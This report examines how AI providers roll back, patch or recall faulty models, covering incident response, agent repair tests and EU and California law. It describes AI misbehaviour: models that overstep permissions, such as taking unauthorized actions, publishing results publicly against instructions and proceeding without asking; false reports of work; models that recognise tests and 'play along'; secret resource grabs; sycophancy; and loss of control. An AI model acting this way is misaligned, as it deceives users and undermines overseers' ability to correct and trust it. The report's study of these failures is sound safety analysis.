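The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Its *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) warns against treating information sharing, incident reporting and incident response as one task, because a mechanism built for all three may do each badly. For example, a company can fix a fault without telling anyone, which leaves other companies to discover it themselves.

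*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers catastrophes in which humans lose control of an AI system, and recommends different measures for accidents and for systems that actively resist control. An accident, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to oversee, calls for automatic circuit breakers that people can reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. Against a resisting system, people have to escalate deliberately and keep the restrictions in place until they have removed the threat, because relaxing too early would undo their progress. Deleting a prompt patch before repairing the model's weights would be the same mistake on a much smaller scale.

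### Faults that survive a rollback

A quick reversal is enough when people can see the fault, the earlier version lacks it, and the harm can be undone. xAI's February 2025 instruction protecting Musk and Trump nearly met these conditions. Users could read the offending line, the company had a prompt without it, and a day of evasive answers probably did little lasting damage. GPT-4o's flattery was just as visible, but the restored version was also sycophantic, and a rollback could not help anyone who had already acted on the model's advice.

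Successive models often share training data and methods, so they can share faults too. OpenAI's models, for example, kept mentioning goblins from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a more serious case, in which a model secretly takes computing power meant for other users. Its developer withdraws it and checks whether earlier models can do the same before restoring any of them. This keeps the service down longer, but a hasty rollback might restore a model that is also dangerous.

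O'Brien and colleagues also warn that a deceptive model might recognize a test and "play along" until it is over. This makes it harder to find the fault and to judge whether a reversal has fixed it. A patched model may pass a test it recognizes and still misbehave in real use, so the provider would underestimate *r*<sub>1</sub>. An older version could look safe for the same reason. Monitoring real use helps only if the model doesn't also recognize the monitoring.

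### Agents that have already acted

A rollback changes what a model does next but doesn't undo what it has already done. This matters most for agents, which send messages, edit files and spend money. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes "rollback infrastructure" to cancel or reverse an agent's actions, such as mistaken financial transactions. Banks and other outside parties would probably have to take part, since an AI company can't reverse a payment by itself.

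In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) tested how well agents running on GPT-5 could repair damage they had caused. After an agent uses a tool, their software has it check for specific problems, such as a sensitive file ending up in an unprotected folder. If it finds one, the agent follows instructions to repair the damage, stops the task and writes a rule to block similar plans in future.

The programming tests covered 25 kinds of risk. Xiao and colleagues treated the harm as irreversible in 18 of them, including deleting sensitive files and posting them online. That count may be too high, because it includes several kinds of faulty code, which a programmer could often rewrite before anyone runs it. For the other seven kinds of risk, the agent repaired all 122 incidents. In a simulated home, where the risks included fires and spills, the agent repaired 134 of 143.

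On average, the programming agent needed 6.9 seconds to detect an incident and 10.5 seconds to repair it, and an agent using a web browser needed 11.7 and 25.9 seconds. That is fast, but someone can copy a posted file in less time. The checks also made safe household and browser tasks take 40–44% longer.

These results probably overstate how well the method would handle an unexpected fault. Xiao and colleagues wrote the checks from descriptions of the risks in the test sets, so the checks were already aimed at the problems being tested. When a language model wrote the instructions, some were impossible to carry out, such as "restore deleted file". The agent also checks its own actions, so a fault in its weights could affect the check and the repair too. Xiao and colleagues suggest passing uncertain cases to a person.

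When an agent saves what it has learned, a fault can remain after a rollback. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) argues that a rollback is only partial unless the provider also checks the agent's memories and summaries, stored copies of its data, any small add-on weights, and other agents that have used its output. Because the provider can repair only the copies it finds, the survey also recommends that users and auditors be able to see where a faulty item came from, challenge the repair and reopen it.

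### Whether quick fixes encourage careless releases

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behavior, so a company should first release a model to a few users, watch it closely and be able to pause or roll it back. O'Brien and colleagues add that some risks arise only after release, as when users connect the model to new tools that make it more capable, or when it interacts badly with other systems. Better testing therefore can't entirely remove the need to correct models after release.

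But O'Brien and colleagues also worry that competition will lead companies to play down risks before release and rely too heavily on fixing them later. In 2023 they noted that some companies had delayed models for safety tests while others had rushed products out.

By the formula's rough estimate, quick correction reduces the number of harmful exchanges per faulty release from 12 million in the 30-day case to 3.45 million in the base case. A company could then release about 3.5 times as many faulty versions before the total harm rose. This assumes that each harmful exchange does a similar, limited amount of damage. If a single answer could help someone make a biological weapon, a fix within hours might come too late, and even a small increase in careless releases could outweigh the benefit of speed.

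OpenAI seems to be more cautious with models it can't recall. In July 2025, it postponed the release of an open-weight model to allow more safety testing. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes OpenAI's head of research, Aidan Clark, as saying, "This one can't be deprecated." This implies a somewhat lower standard for models that OpenAI can withdraw. That is reasonable for faults like a flattering tone, but it would be careless for an agent that can do irreversible damage.

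### Two decisions at OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI paused one model and later restored it, and canceled the release of another. The paused model was a general-purpose system built to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, it took unauthorized actions that OpenAI's tests had not covered.

OpenAI paused access and made several changes before restoring it:

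- It turned the failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work until the user has checked it.
- It made the model's actions easier for users to inspect.

OpenAI then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the misses to be of low severity. By July 20, several weeks after restoring limited access, it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards.

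This is moderately good evidence that the repair worked. Few cases were replayed, and because the model's behavior varies, it may not have attempted the same bad action again. The cases also came from known failures, so they could not test the safeguards against new ones. Given these gaps, OpenAI was sensible to keep access limited and continue monitoring.

Even a pause inside the company could not undo everything. The model had published one result on a public website, although its instructions allowed it to share results only internally. OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other people had already used the technique in their own work. The disclosure did no harm in this case.

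The canceled model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due for public release in October. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less prone to laziness but had become worse in two other ways: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a tradeoff between keeping a model within its task and stopping it from giving up on difficult work.

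Both models exceeded their authority, but OpenAI could contain the long-running one much more easily. Its users were employees, and OpenAI could inspect their sessions and cut off their access at once. GPT-6.1 Astra would have acted on customers' computers and accounts, where OpenAI could not reverse the results, and its false reports could have kept users from noticing. OpenAI could have rolled it back after release, but that would probably not have been enough. A prompt telling it to ask permission more often might have reduced the overstepping, but it might also have brought back the laziness.

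Outsiders had found it hard to check OpenAI's May 2025 promise to treat deception as a reason to block a launch. With this cancellation, the company gave up a planned release partly because of deception. It has also moved some decisions earlier. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

### What the law requires

Under Article 20 of the European Union's AI Act, a provider that has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately bring it into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because it flatters users.

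These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to the most capable ones. Article 55 requires providers of those models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

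| Rule | When it applies | What it requires | Would a prompt patch satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 20 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system that breaks the rules | Yes, if the patch restores compliance |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Since August 2, 2025 | Report serious incidents and possible corrective measures | No, the provider still has to report |
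| AI Act, Article 93 | Commission enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as the Commission requests | Perhaps for reducing a risk, but not for a withdrawal or recall |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model if necessary to keep its systemic risks acceptable | Only if it makes the risk acceptable |
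| California's SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents | No, the provider still has to report |

The AI Act defines a recall as getting a system returned, taking it out of service or disabling its use. A prompt patch does none of these, because the same model keeps running. Rolling back a hosted model comes closer if nobody can still use the faulty version, including API customers who have pinned it.

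Even where a patch is legally sufficient, the provider would need evidence that it works. The responsible provider also may not be the company that made the model. A firm that sells a hiring tool built on another company's model can edit its own prompt, but it can't repair the weights or decide how long the maker keeps an older version running.

Companies that sign the EU code agree to send a first report within 10 days of learning that a model may have been involved in a death, and within 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. OpenAI completed its GPT-4o rollback five days after the update began, so a provider could finish a similar rollback before its report was due. The report would still be useful because it could reveal harm that continued afterward.

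SB 53 does not require developers to recall a model or roll it back. It gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition of such incidents centers on catastrophic risks and loss of control, so flattery or hateful posts from a model would not normally qualify. Companies' own policies have a similar gap. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that every policy it studied relied on capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

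State attorneys general have addressed the kind of fault GPT-4o had more directly. In December 2025, dozens of them wrote to OpenAI, xAI and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" and asked for safeguards including recall procedures. The letter itself created no legal duty, but attorneys general can sue under existing consumer protection laws. A prompt patch might make a recall unnecessary if tests showed that it stopped the harmful answers, but it would not be a recall procedure.

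The US government's June 2026 order to Anthropic barred foreign nationals from accessing two models regardless of how the models behaved, so a prompt patch could not have satisfied it.
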